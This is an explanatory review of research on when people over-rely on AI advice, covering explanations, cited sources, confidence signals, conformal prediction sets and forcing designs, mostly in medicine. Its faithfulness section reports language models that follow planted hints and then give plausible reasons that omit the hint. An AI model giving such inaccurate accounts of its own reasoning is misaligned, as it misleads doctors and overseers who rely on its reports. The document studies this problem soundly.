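The form of the explanation mattered just as much. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace each step themselves, and the directions did not reduce overreliance compared with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. That group was very small, but the result suggests people do not follow bad advice when the mistake is obvious.

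People also followed wrong advice less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, even a perfect check adds an average of only 0.2 cents at the lower rate, compared with 10 cents at the higher rate. Many participants in the low-paid condition may therefore have sensibly chosen not to check, rather than been misled by the AI.

This account also helps explain the *JAMA* result. A clinician who checked a heat map and found it suspicious still had to do the whole diagnosis, so the map saved little effort. Clinicians also had little to gain from checking, since no patient stood to benefit. In a real ward, a correct diagnosis matters far more but time is much scarcer, so clinicians might check more or less than they did in the study.

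The maze task is only partly comparable to medicine. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, however the AI arrived at it, but a heat map cannot prove that a patient has pneumonia. The maze explanations were also accurate by design, and post hoc explanations of real models may not be.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

Most experiments show some people only the AI's answer and others the answer with an explanation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, also tried showing the same person the answer first and then the explanation. Twenty-seven master's students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. The explanation was either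 a heat map or a few written reasons.

| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made participants more accurate, but then seeing the explanation raised only their confidence. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. There was therefore no sign that explanations helped them find the AI's mistakes, although an experiment with only 27 participants could have missed a modest effect.

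Cohen and colleagues then gave similar puzzles to 100 students in five groups. Students without AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI got 53.5% to 60.5%. Adding written reasons, heat maps or the AI's probability for each answer made no significant difference compared with showing the answer alone.

The result was quite different for LSAT questions. Eighty students answered ten questions each, and the AI was right on six of the ten. The table shows how often students agreed with the AI when it was right, and how often they answered correctly when it was wrong.

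| What students saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With an AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI-written explanations helped students both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They raised overall accuracy by 24 percentage points compared with showing students only the AI's answer. About 16 of those points came from students accepting more right answers, and the other 8 from students rejecting wrong answers and finding the correct ones. Students given explanations were also more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time, so they can't have agreed with it every time. But they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

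One possible reason is that students could compare a written argument with the wording of an LSAT question. If the argument relied on a claim that the passage did not make, they could find the gap by rereading a few lines. In the visual puzzles, they had to translate sentences into shapes and positions before they could check them. This would fit the maze results, but Cohen and colleagues point out that the AI models and the quality of the explanations also differed between the tasks. Each LSAT group had only 20 students, and none were professionals making high-risk decisions.

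### What it takes to expose an error

An explanation can reveal a flaw in a model's reasoning only if it is faithful to that reasoning. If a pneumonia model relies on bone density but the heat map highlights the lungs, even a careful clinician will find nothing wrong. The maze path is an exception because a valid path proves the answer even if the AI found it in some other way, but few high-risk decisions come with that kind of proof.

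The user must also be able to check the explanation against something other than the AI. A student can compare an argument with the text of a question, and a doctor can compare a glucose reading with the laboratory report. A clinician can't check a highlighted patch of lung this way, because they have to interpret the patch themselves, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

Finally, checking has to be worth the effort, and it becomes less worthwhile as the AI gets more accurate. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a clinician who checks every case catches an average of one error every 20 minutes. If it is right 99% of the time, catching one error takes an average of 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours. An explanation that cut each check to ten seconds would reduce that to about 33 minutes.

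## What happens when the AI explains itself in words and cites sources?

Many professionals now consult large language models, the text-generating AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, which usually give reasons with their answers. For a breathless patient, a model might recommend a scan for a blood clot in the lung, give the patient's fast heart rate and low oxygen level as reasons, and cite a guideline. A doctor can read this explanation more easily than a heat map and compare it with the patient's notes.

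A heat map comes from a separate method, but a language model writes its reasons the same way it writes its answer, by producing text that is likely to come next. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that such explanations are arguments that the answer is correct rather than reports of why the model gave it. They add that developers often train models on people's preferences, and that people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations.

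A written reason can therefore be true but unfaithful. Suppose the model recommended the scan only because the referral letter mentioned a suspected clot, and its explanation cited the heart rate and oxygen level instead. Both are in the notes and support a scan, so this patient comes to no harm. But if the next patient's letter is wrong, the model may repeat the letter's mistake and give other reasons for its recommendation.

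### Do the written reasons match what produced the answer?

One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to add something that sways the AI's answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions, and they got between 86% and 92% right. The researchers then added a hint to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct, and the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude mentioned it about half the time.

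The hints were blunt, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat such hints as instructions. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis. If the model adopts that diagnosis and justifies it with the patient's symptoms, the doctor may mistake the letter and the AI's answer for two independent opinions.

Newer models still have this problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) notes that models trained to write out their reasoning before answering give more faithful explanations than models without that training. But in a 2025 test it cites, when these models used a hint, they acknowledged it less than 20% of the time.

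Another test is to remove a model's stated reasons from the question and see whether its answer changes. Afolabi's team had each model quote the phrase behind every step of its reasoning, then blanked out one phrase at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six other models on 150 questions, in which 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. In one case, GPT-4o-mini diagnosed a newborn with a genetic disorder, citing her facial abnormalities and heart defect, among other things. Removing the heart defect changed its answer, but removing the facial abnormalities did not.

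Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often add plausible reasons after the fact. Removal tests are weaker evidence for this than hints, because a model may use a piece of information and still give the same answer without it. A doctor who used four clear signs to diagnose a disease, for example, would reach the same diagnosis from any three. Removal tests also make unstable models look faithful. A model that picked at random from five options would change its answer 80% of the time whatever the researchers removed, so it would appear far more faithful than any of the six real models.

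Both problems may help explain an odd result in the same study. Removing a cited concept mattered in 21% of cases when the model's answer was right, but in 40% when it was wrong. Models tend to be right on easy questions, where there are plenty of clues and the answer is stable.

Faithfulness also depends on the task. According to research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but a model can keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. The steps of a difficult dose calculation may therefore deserve more weight than the reasons given for an obvious diagnosis. Readers usually can't tell whether the model needed the reasoning they are looking at. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a checklist of good clinical reasoning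 won't show this either, because an answer can be complete and correct even if the stated reasons played no part in producing it.

A doctor who can check the argument for the scan, as people could check the path through the maze, doesn't need the explanation to be faithful. But a doctor who wants to know when the model is likely to go wrong needs a faithful one, because an unfaithful explanation leaves out what would cause the next mistake, such as the referral letter.

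### Written reasons can make wrong answers more convincing

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with heat maps. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each assessed 80 X-rays with suggestions from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Twenty of the X-rays came with no explanation, and the rest came with a heat map, a short written explanation or both.

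Participants liked the written explanations best. They also thought the AI was more accurate with written explanations than with heat maps, although the same model made all the suggestions. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants were about 6 percentage points less accurate with written explanations than with heat maps, and about 7 points less accurate than with both together.

The most misleading explanations were largely true. Three radiologists rated how much correct information each written explanation contained. When a wrong suggestion came with a relatively accurate explanation, participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation. A true description can accompany a wrong diagnosis, just as a well-placed heat map can. Current models get more facts right than the much less capable system in this study. That should help when their answer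 is correct, but it could make their remaining mistakes harder to notice.

Kim's team found a similar effect outside medicine. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an imaginary language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves.

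*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested whether training protects professionals from errors in AI advice. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six patients.

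| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The reasoning score covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the other cases were unaffected, a 14-point average difference implies an average loss of about 28 points on the flawed cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

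Every physician could consult the AI, so these figures don't show that the physicians would have done better without it. The gap reflects both the harm from flawed advice and the loss of the help that the other physicians got on the same three cases. The *JAMA* study of biased models separated these effects by also measuring clinicians without AI. Still, the planted errors were clinically significant, and 20 hours of training did not protect the physicians from them. Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, has since tested whether a nudge could make AI-trained physicians more careful.

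### Evidence that people can open

A cited source seems easier to check than a stated reason, because it exists independently of the model and the reader can open it. In Kim's experiment, clickable sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though explanations increased reliance on right answers more than sources did.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even if the researchers had picked the citations at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

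Whether people check an AI's sources depends partly on how easy it is. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in Kim's experiment opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren's team put the evidence one click away, on the same screen as the AI's answer. They gave 208 online participants eight claims to assess. An AI judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was, and participants could open the two documents it had used. They then chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

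One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged it false with only 31% certainty. The documents showed that the claim distorted a quotation. According to the original, a badly placed windmill might never recover the energy used to build it, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. A participant who read this could see that the verdict was right without knowing how the AI had reached it.

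All three groups could open the documents, but only two also saw a written explanation. One kind of explanation gave reasons for the verdict, and the other for the AI's level of certainty.

| What participants saw | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Opened both documents for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Documents and reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
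| Documents and reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations reduced how much people read but had no significant effect on how often they used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. This result is more encouraging than Kim's because the explanations did not noticeably increase reliance on wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues suggest this was because their explanations referred to specific parts of the documents, which made inconsistencies easier to spot.

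However, the experiment doesn't show how much the evidence helped, because every group received it. People still accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants looked for other signs of quality, such as statistics, which may make a document look authoritative even when they are wrong.

People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less, although both links were weak. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." If trust reduces checking, people who come to trust a system because of its good answers will also check its bad answers less.

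### When the AI shows its searches

Some systems show users their sources within a record of each step taken before answering, which can include searching the medical literature, zooming in on part of an image or running a clinical calculator. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman with poorly controlled asthma and a dangerously fast heartbeat. The model first considers adenosine, the standard treatment. It then searches for the drug's safety in people with asthma, finds a guideline warning against it, and recommends verapamil instead.

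Three US physicians compared two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, one with tools and one without, on 315 cases that included images. They preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84% of cases, and in 45% of those the main reason was that it cited guidelines or other literature. They also ranked the final answers of both versions and an older model, GPT-4o. The version with tools came first in 49% of cases, although its answer was right in only 34.9%.

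Yan and colleagues report that the physicians over-relied on 23.9% of the tool-using version's wrong answers, meaning they ranked them first. This probably overstates the problem, because one of the three answers had to come first even if all were wrong, and a physician could rank an answer first without being willing to act on it. The physicians also ranked about 95% of the tool-using version's right answers first, so they could often recognise a good answer. But they did not solve the cases alone beforehand, so their own knowledge may have helped them more than the visible searches did.

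Unlike a stated reason, a record of a search shows something the system actually did, but it does not show why the model chose that search or how the result affected its answer. The physicians sometimes noticed that the model had found relevant literature but misapplied it. This happened in 15 of the 50 cases in which they rejected the reasoning of the version with tools.

### The CORA study

The best evidence on how doctors use cited sources comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Chanda, who also led the melanoma experiment, and colleagues built CORA, an assistant for questions about skin disease. For the part of the study with doctors, CORA searched 72 European guidelines and a dermatology textbook. If the results seemed insufficient, it rewrote the query and searched again, up to three times in all.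 A language model then received the ten most relevant passages, with instructions to answer only from them and list the ones it used.

Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, nearly all of whom had finished their specialist training, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the letter of the answer CORA chose and the passages it cited. CORA gave no written reasons. Software had highlighted the relevant sentences in those passages, and the researchers had hidden the names of the guidelines and textbook. The physicians rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, and could then change their own answer.

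The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved and only one got worse. RAIR, the share of right advice adopted, and RSR, the share of wrong advice resisted, were both about 64%. Their sum is well over 100%, which indicates that the physicians could tell right advice from wrong to some extent.

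The picture changes when the decisions are divided by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| | Passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right and the physician wrong: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA was wrong and the physician right: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

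Physicians often accepted a wrong answer from CORA once a passage had convinced them. When they saw support for CORA's answer, they gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%), not far below the 77% of cases in which they switched to CORA when it was right. When they saw no support, they gave up a right answer only twice.

The physicians' protection therefore depended on judging the passages well, which they did with only moderate success. In these disagreements, they found support for 71% of CORA's right answers but also for 48% of its wrong ones. In another 44 decisions, both the physician and CORA started out wrong. The paper's counts imply that none of these ended with the right answer. The physicians found no supporting passage in about half of them, but noticing weak evidence wasn't enough to give them the correct diagnosis.

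Caution also led physicians to keep 33 wrong answers in the disagreements where they saw no support. CORA was right in two thirds of those disagreements. It was right in 87.5% of all 736 decisions, so physicians would have scored about 5 points higher if they had always copied it. But they would also have given up all 48 of the right answers that CORA contradicted, instead of 17.

The researchers did not randomize which answers seemed well supported, so the table does not prove that apparent support caused physicians to switch. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who were unsure of their own answer, or already leaning toward CORA's, may have been more willing to see support. The figures for wrong advice are based on 23 and 25 decisions. The difference between them is probably not due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are 17%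 to 53% with support and 79% to 100% without.

The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, and no group that reconsidered the question without CORA. Some of the 12-point gain may have come from taking a second look, and it is unknown how much came from the cited passages.

The answers came from Llama 4 Scout, an older model that the researchers chose because hospitals can run it on their own computers. Across all the questions for which CORA found sufficient evidence, it answered about 87% correctly with Llama and 93% with GPT-5. Current models would give wrong advice less often, but the study doesn't show whether physicians would reject a larger share of the wrong advice that remained.

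Llama's answers may not have come from the passages it cited. The passages raised its accuracy on that set by only 1.4 points, so it could probably have answered most of the questions without them. They helped more on new case reports, raising its accuracy by nearly 11 points. A citation can therefore be unfaithful in the same way as a stated reason, since the model may produce an answer without using a passage and then cite one that fits.

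### Is a source better than a stated reason?

If an explanation misstates how the model reached its advice, that matters less when it cites a source, because the source's value doesn't depend on how the model used it. A guideline that warns against adenosine in asthma is a reason to avoid the drug whether or not the model read it. Without a source, a doctor who doesn't know about the risk has only the model's output to rely on. In this respect, a source that the user can open is a better basis for trust than an explanation alone.

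CORA shows that opening the cited sources isn't enough. Unlike most people in Kim's experiment, the physicians in CORA could not ignore the sources. Yet when the AI gave a wrong answer that contradicted their own right one, they still found support for the AI's answer nearly half the time.

A cited passage can be genuine, accurate and about the right disease without supporting the AI's advice. Suppose an AI recommends the antibiotic doxycycline to a pregnant woman with rosacea, a skin condition, and cites a guideline that recommends the drug for rosacea. A doctor who checks the guideline will find that the AI reported it correctly, and may feel that this confirms the advice. But doctors usually avoid doxycycline during pregnancy, so if the passage doesn't mention pregnancy, it doesn't support giving the drug to this patient.

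Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should indicate whether a source establishes the answer or is only about the same subject. This would help if the system could reliably tell the difference, but a model that has misapplied a passage may also misjudge whether it establishes the answer. Systems could also show the best evidence for competing answers, as Miller proposed for the skin lesion. A doctor shown a passage on treating rosacea during pregnancy would see the problem even without having thought to look for it.

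Chanda's team propose an experiment to test whether apparent support causes doctors to accept wrong advice. It would vary the answer and the evidence separately, so doctors would see right and wrong answers, each with passages that support it, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages.

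## Do confidence levels, what-if tests and prompts to check work better?

Stated reasons and cited sources can both make wrong advice more convincing. The case for actionable and interpretable AI relies mainly on two other features, confidence levels and inputs that users can change. Researchers have also tried showing several possible answers, telling users where the AI is weak, and making people think before they see the advice.

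### Confidence levels

A system's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, the system should be right in about 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated until developers adjust the networks' confidence levels using cases with known answers.

Calibrated confidence levels can still be unhelpful. Suppose two calibrated systems are each right in 80% of cases. One reports 80% confidence in every case, while the other reports 95% in half of them and 65% in the rest. Only the second system's confidence levels help a doctor decide which advice to doubt.

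The doctor also needs a more accurate alternative when the system is not confident. A doctor who is right 75% of the time on both kinds of case would be right 85% of the time by following the second system when it is confident and ignoring it otherwise. But if the doctor is right on 90% of the cases where the system is confident and 60% of the others, the same strategy gives 77.5% accuracy, which is worse than always following the system.

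Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to judge from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers answered alone and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half of them also saw the AI's confidence, shown as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. These workers chose the AI's answer more often when its confidence was high, even in a version of the task that hid the AI's answer until they had chosen. The workers who didn't see the AI's confidence chose its answer about equally often whether that confidence was high or low.

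Seeing the AI's confidence did not make the workers' final answers more accurate. Alone, the workers were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI, and they did worse than the AI even on the cases it was unsure about. In a follow-up, nine people saw a chart of how much each factor contributed to the AI's answer instead of its confidence. They followed the AI about as often when it was unsure as when it was confident, but the group was too small to support a firm conclusion.

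Even professionals may not become more accurate when they see an AI's probability estimates. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. Measured against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, yet on average they became no more accurate. The AI's estimates improved their accuracy when it was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure.

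Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated its estimate as independent evidence although both came from the same X-ray. A simplified version of their model is:

Revised odds = own odds × (AI's evidence)^*b*

Here "AI's evidence" is the factor by which the AI's estimate should change the odds of disease, and *b* is 1 for someone who gives it full weight. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI responds to the same shadow, and its estimate would multiply the odds by 4 if it were independent evidence. A radiologist who gives it half weight (*b* = 0.5) multiplies the odds by 2 and arrives at 33%. But if the AI found only what the radiologist had already considered, the correct factor is 1, and the radiologist should have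 stayed at 20%.

Giving the AI too little weight would only waste some of its help, but counting the same evidence twice can make a radiologist less accurate than they were without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate. The AI's confidence might then be more useful for deciding who handles a case than for informing the radiologist's judgment. However, the experiment compared the AI's probabilities with no AI, so it doesn't show whether radiologists would have done better or worse with a plain yes or no.

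*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) compared AI advice with and without confidence levels. Thirty pharmacists looked at photographs of filled bottles and decided whether each contained the right drug. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with an AI that showed whether the pills matched the prescription in imprint, colour, shape and score line. Half of the pharmacists also saw a chart of the AI's probabilities. The table shows how often they made the right decision.

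| Bottle and advice | No AI | AI without probabilities | AI with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI says reject | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI says accept | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI says accept | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI says reject | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the probabilities protected pharmacists from approving the wrong drug when the AI gave bad advice, but they have little evidence for this. The AI wrongly approved only two bottles per pharmacist, so with 15 pharmacists in each group, the second row compares 23 correct decisions out of 30 with 25 out of 30.

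The pharmacists who saw probabilities were also more cautious when the AI was right. They rejected about 6% of the correctly filled bottles that it approved, compared with 1% in the other group. In the experiment, 24 of every 100 bottles contained the wrong drug. If only 15 in every 1,000 did in a real pharmacy, and the AI was always right, the rates in the table imply that adding probabilities would catch less than one extra wrong drug and cause about 50 needless rejections for every 1,000 bottles. That could still be worthwhile, because a needless rejection only means a second look and a wrong drug can do serious harm, but the trade-off would be much worse than in the experiment.

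### Traffic lights for physicians

A trial posted in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested confidence signals on advice from a language model. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

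Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, meant to remind them that it makes mistakes, and a confidence rating for each recommendation, with a coloured light. According to the trial's registration, the software averaged confidence ratings from three language models. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

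Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's earlier trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. The benefit of the signals appears to be about half as large as that drop, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

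This result is more encouraging than that of the melanoma experiment, in which dermatologists trusted the system's uncertain diagnoses as much as its confident ones. A red light is harder to overlook than the phrase "some evidence". The trial tested the light and the accuracy figure only together, so the figure may also have contributed. The scores include cases with sound advice as well as cases with wrong advice, so some of the gain could have come from physicians accepting good advice more readily.

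The planted errors may also have made the lights look more reliable than they would be in practice. When researchers insert a mistake into a sound recommendation, other models have a fair chance of spotting it. When ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, models with similar training may be more likely to miss it. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, so ChatGPT was partly rating its own advice. A hospital could check this before using such a system by collecting real errors and counting how many get a red light.

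### Several answers instead of one

When a system is unsure, it can offer several answers. A method called conformal prediction chooses how many, so that the set contains the right answer at a rate fixed in advance, such as 90%. It works with any model that gives each possible answer a probability:

1. Developers run the model on cases with known answers. For each case they record a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means the model did badly.
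2. They sort the scores and pick a cut-off that about 90% of the cases fall within. With 99 cases, it is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new patient, the system lists every answer whose score is below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the system lists every diagnosis that the model gives a probability above 15%. A patient with a 92% probability of pneumonia gets a single diagnosis. A patient with 45% for pneumonia, 35% for heart failure and 18% for chronic lung disease gets all three, and the doctor can see from the length of the list that the prediction is uncertain.

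The 90% rate is guaranteed if new patients resemble the cases that set the cut-off, but it is an average across all patients. If a fifth of patients are unusual, for example, the sets could contain the right answer for only 70% of them and 95% of the rest, and the overall rate would still be 90%.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested these sets with 450 online volunteers in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. The volunteers identified objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, named the emotion in online comments, or sorted names in sentences into types. In each task, one group worked alone, one always saw the model's top three answers, and one saw sets of varying size. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that both contained the right answer about equally often, and told volunteers the rate.

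In all three tasks, people who saw the varying sets were more accurate than those who saw three answers. For the comments, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4%. The sets helped most when they contained only one answer. Such a set is a high-confidence recommendation, and the experiment did not test whether a single answer with a confidence level would have worked as well.

The model's first choice for the comments was right 67.2% of the time, so volunteers would have done better to copy it, and the same was true for the names. The sets did not reliably save time. The model was poor at recognising some objects in the photographs, such as bandages and batteries, and people with its sets tended to do worse on these than people working alone.

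Medical studies have so far mostly examined the sets themselves. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) tested them on models that classify cancers. When the model's first choice was wrong, the set included the right answer about 80% of the time. For one breast cancer patient, the set listed three possibilities that differed in the tumour's level of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. A doctor could order another HER2 test in response, which makes the set actionable in Kott and colleagues' sense.

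Other sets would be less useful. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets for images of cervical cells with several experts' labels for the same images. The sets reliably contained the right label but often included unlikely ones too. A doctor who tested for every label in such a set would put patients through needless tests.

There is also no well-defined best way to use a set, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. A set containing pneumonia and heart failure could mean that the model gives them 40% each, or 75% and 16%. A doctor can't tell which from the set, but could from calibrated probabilities.

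### Changing the inputs

Kott and colleagues' sense of "interpretable" depends on users changing inputs and seeing how the advice responds. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues gave online participants different ways to learn how an algorithm judged university applications. Participants who could change an applicant's details and see the result understood the algorithm better than those given a static explanation, but they took longer and did not trust its decisions more.

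Better understanding does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) studied people who made predictions with an AI's help, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Interactive explanations made the AI seem more useful to them but did little to improve their accuracy, and may have reinforced their biases.

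A loan officer who moves the income slider in a what-if test might find that the advice changes from "refuse" to "approve" at $42,000. The officer then knows where the model draws the line, but not whether that is the right place for it. The test exposes a mistake only if the result conflicts with something the officer already knows, such as when more debt makes approval more likely. An officer who thinks income is what matters will probably try that slider first, find that it changes the advice, and take that as confirmation.

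These experiments used lay volunteers, who had little knowledge of their own to compare with the model's behaviour. An experienced loan officer or doctor might notice more. Still, the results weaken the assumption that people will know when to follow a system if they can test it.

### Telling users where the AI is weak

Designers can look for a model's weaknesses in advance instead of leaving users to discover them. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to predict when the first would be wrong. The first model judged whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year and was right 80% of the time. The second was a decision tree that sorted people into groups by features such as age and occupation, so the researchers could calculate how often the first model was right about each group.

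They then gave 272 online volunteers 40 people to judge, with different kinds of help.

| What volunteers saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and its confidence | 82.5% |
| AI's answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and their averages were also above the AI's 80%. The two groups did not clearly differ from each other, so the second model gave no measurable advantage over ordinary confidence levels, which are much easier to produce.

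The comparison didn't test whether describing the AI's weaknesses helps, because volunteers saw only a percentage. The researchers considered showing the decision tree but feared it would overwhelm people. A volunteer might read that the AI was 60% accurate for similar people, but not that it was less accurate for, say, self-employed people near retirement. A description like that could help a professional who knows something extra about the case. The tree would first have to become more accurate, since it could tell the first model's mistakes from its correct answers only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

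Behzad and colleagues also tested what happens when such numbers mislead. The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people, and the researchers chose four of these cases because its confidence was low and four because it was high. Volunteers who saw either kind of number followed the AI's wrong answers less when its confidence was low, and more when it was high, than volunteers who saw only the answer. A high confidence level makes people more likely to follow the AI whether or not it is right, so showing confidence helps only to the extent that the AI's mistakes come with low confidence.

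### Making people think first

These features give people more information, which they may ignore. Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt quick, intuitive decisions, for example by asking for the user's own answer before showing the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared three such designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 online participants. The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

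Results with professionals conflict. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians diagnosed cases while thinking aloud. They were most accurate when they received the AI's advice after making their own first diagnosis, less accurate when they received it with the case, and least accurate without AI. Those who diagnosed first examined the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

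*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of veterinary radiologists that found the opposite. The radiologists did better when they saw the AI's findings from the start. Those who had to answer first rarely changed their minds and found the AI less useful. Answering first can make people examine a case properly, but it can also make them defend their answer. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the person or the AI is more often right when they disagree.

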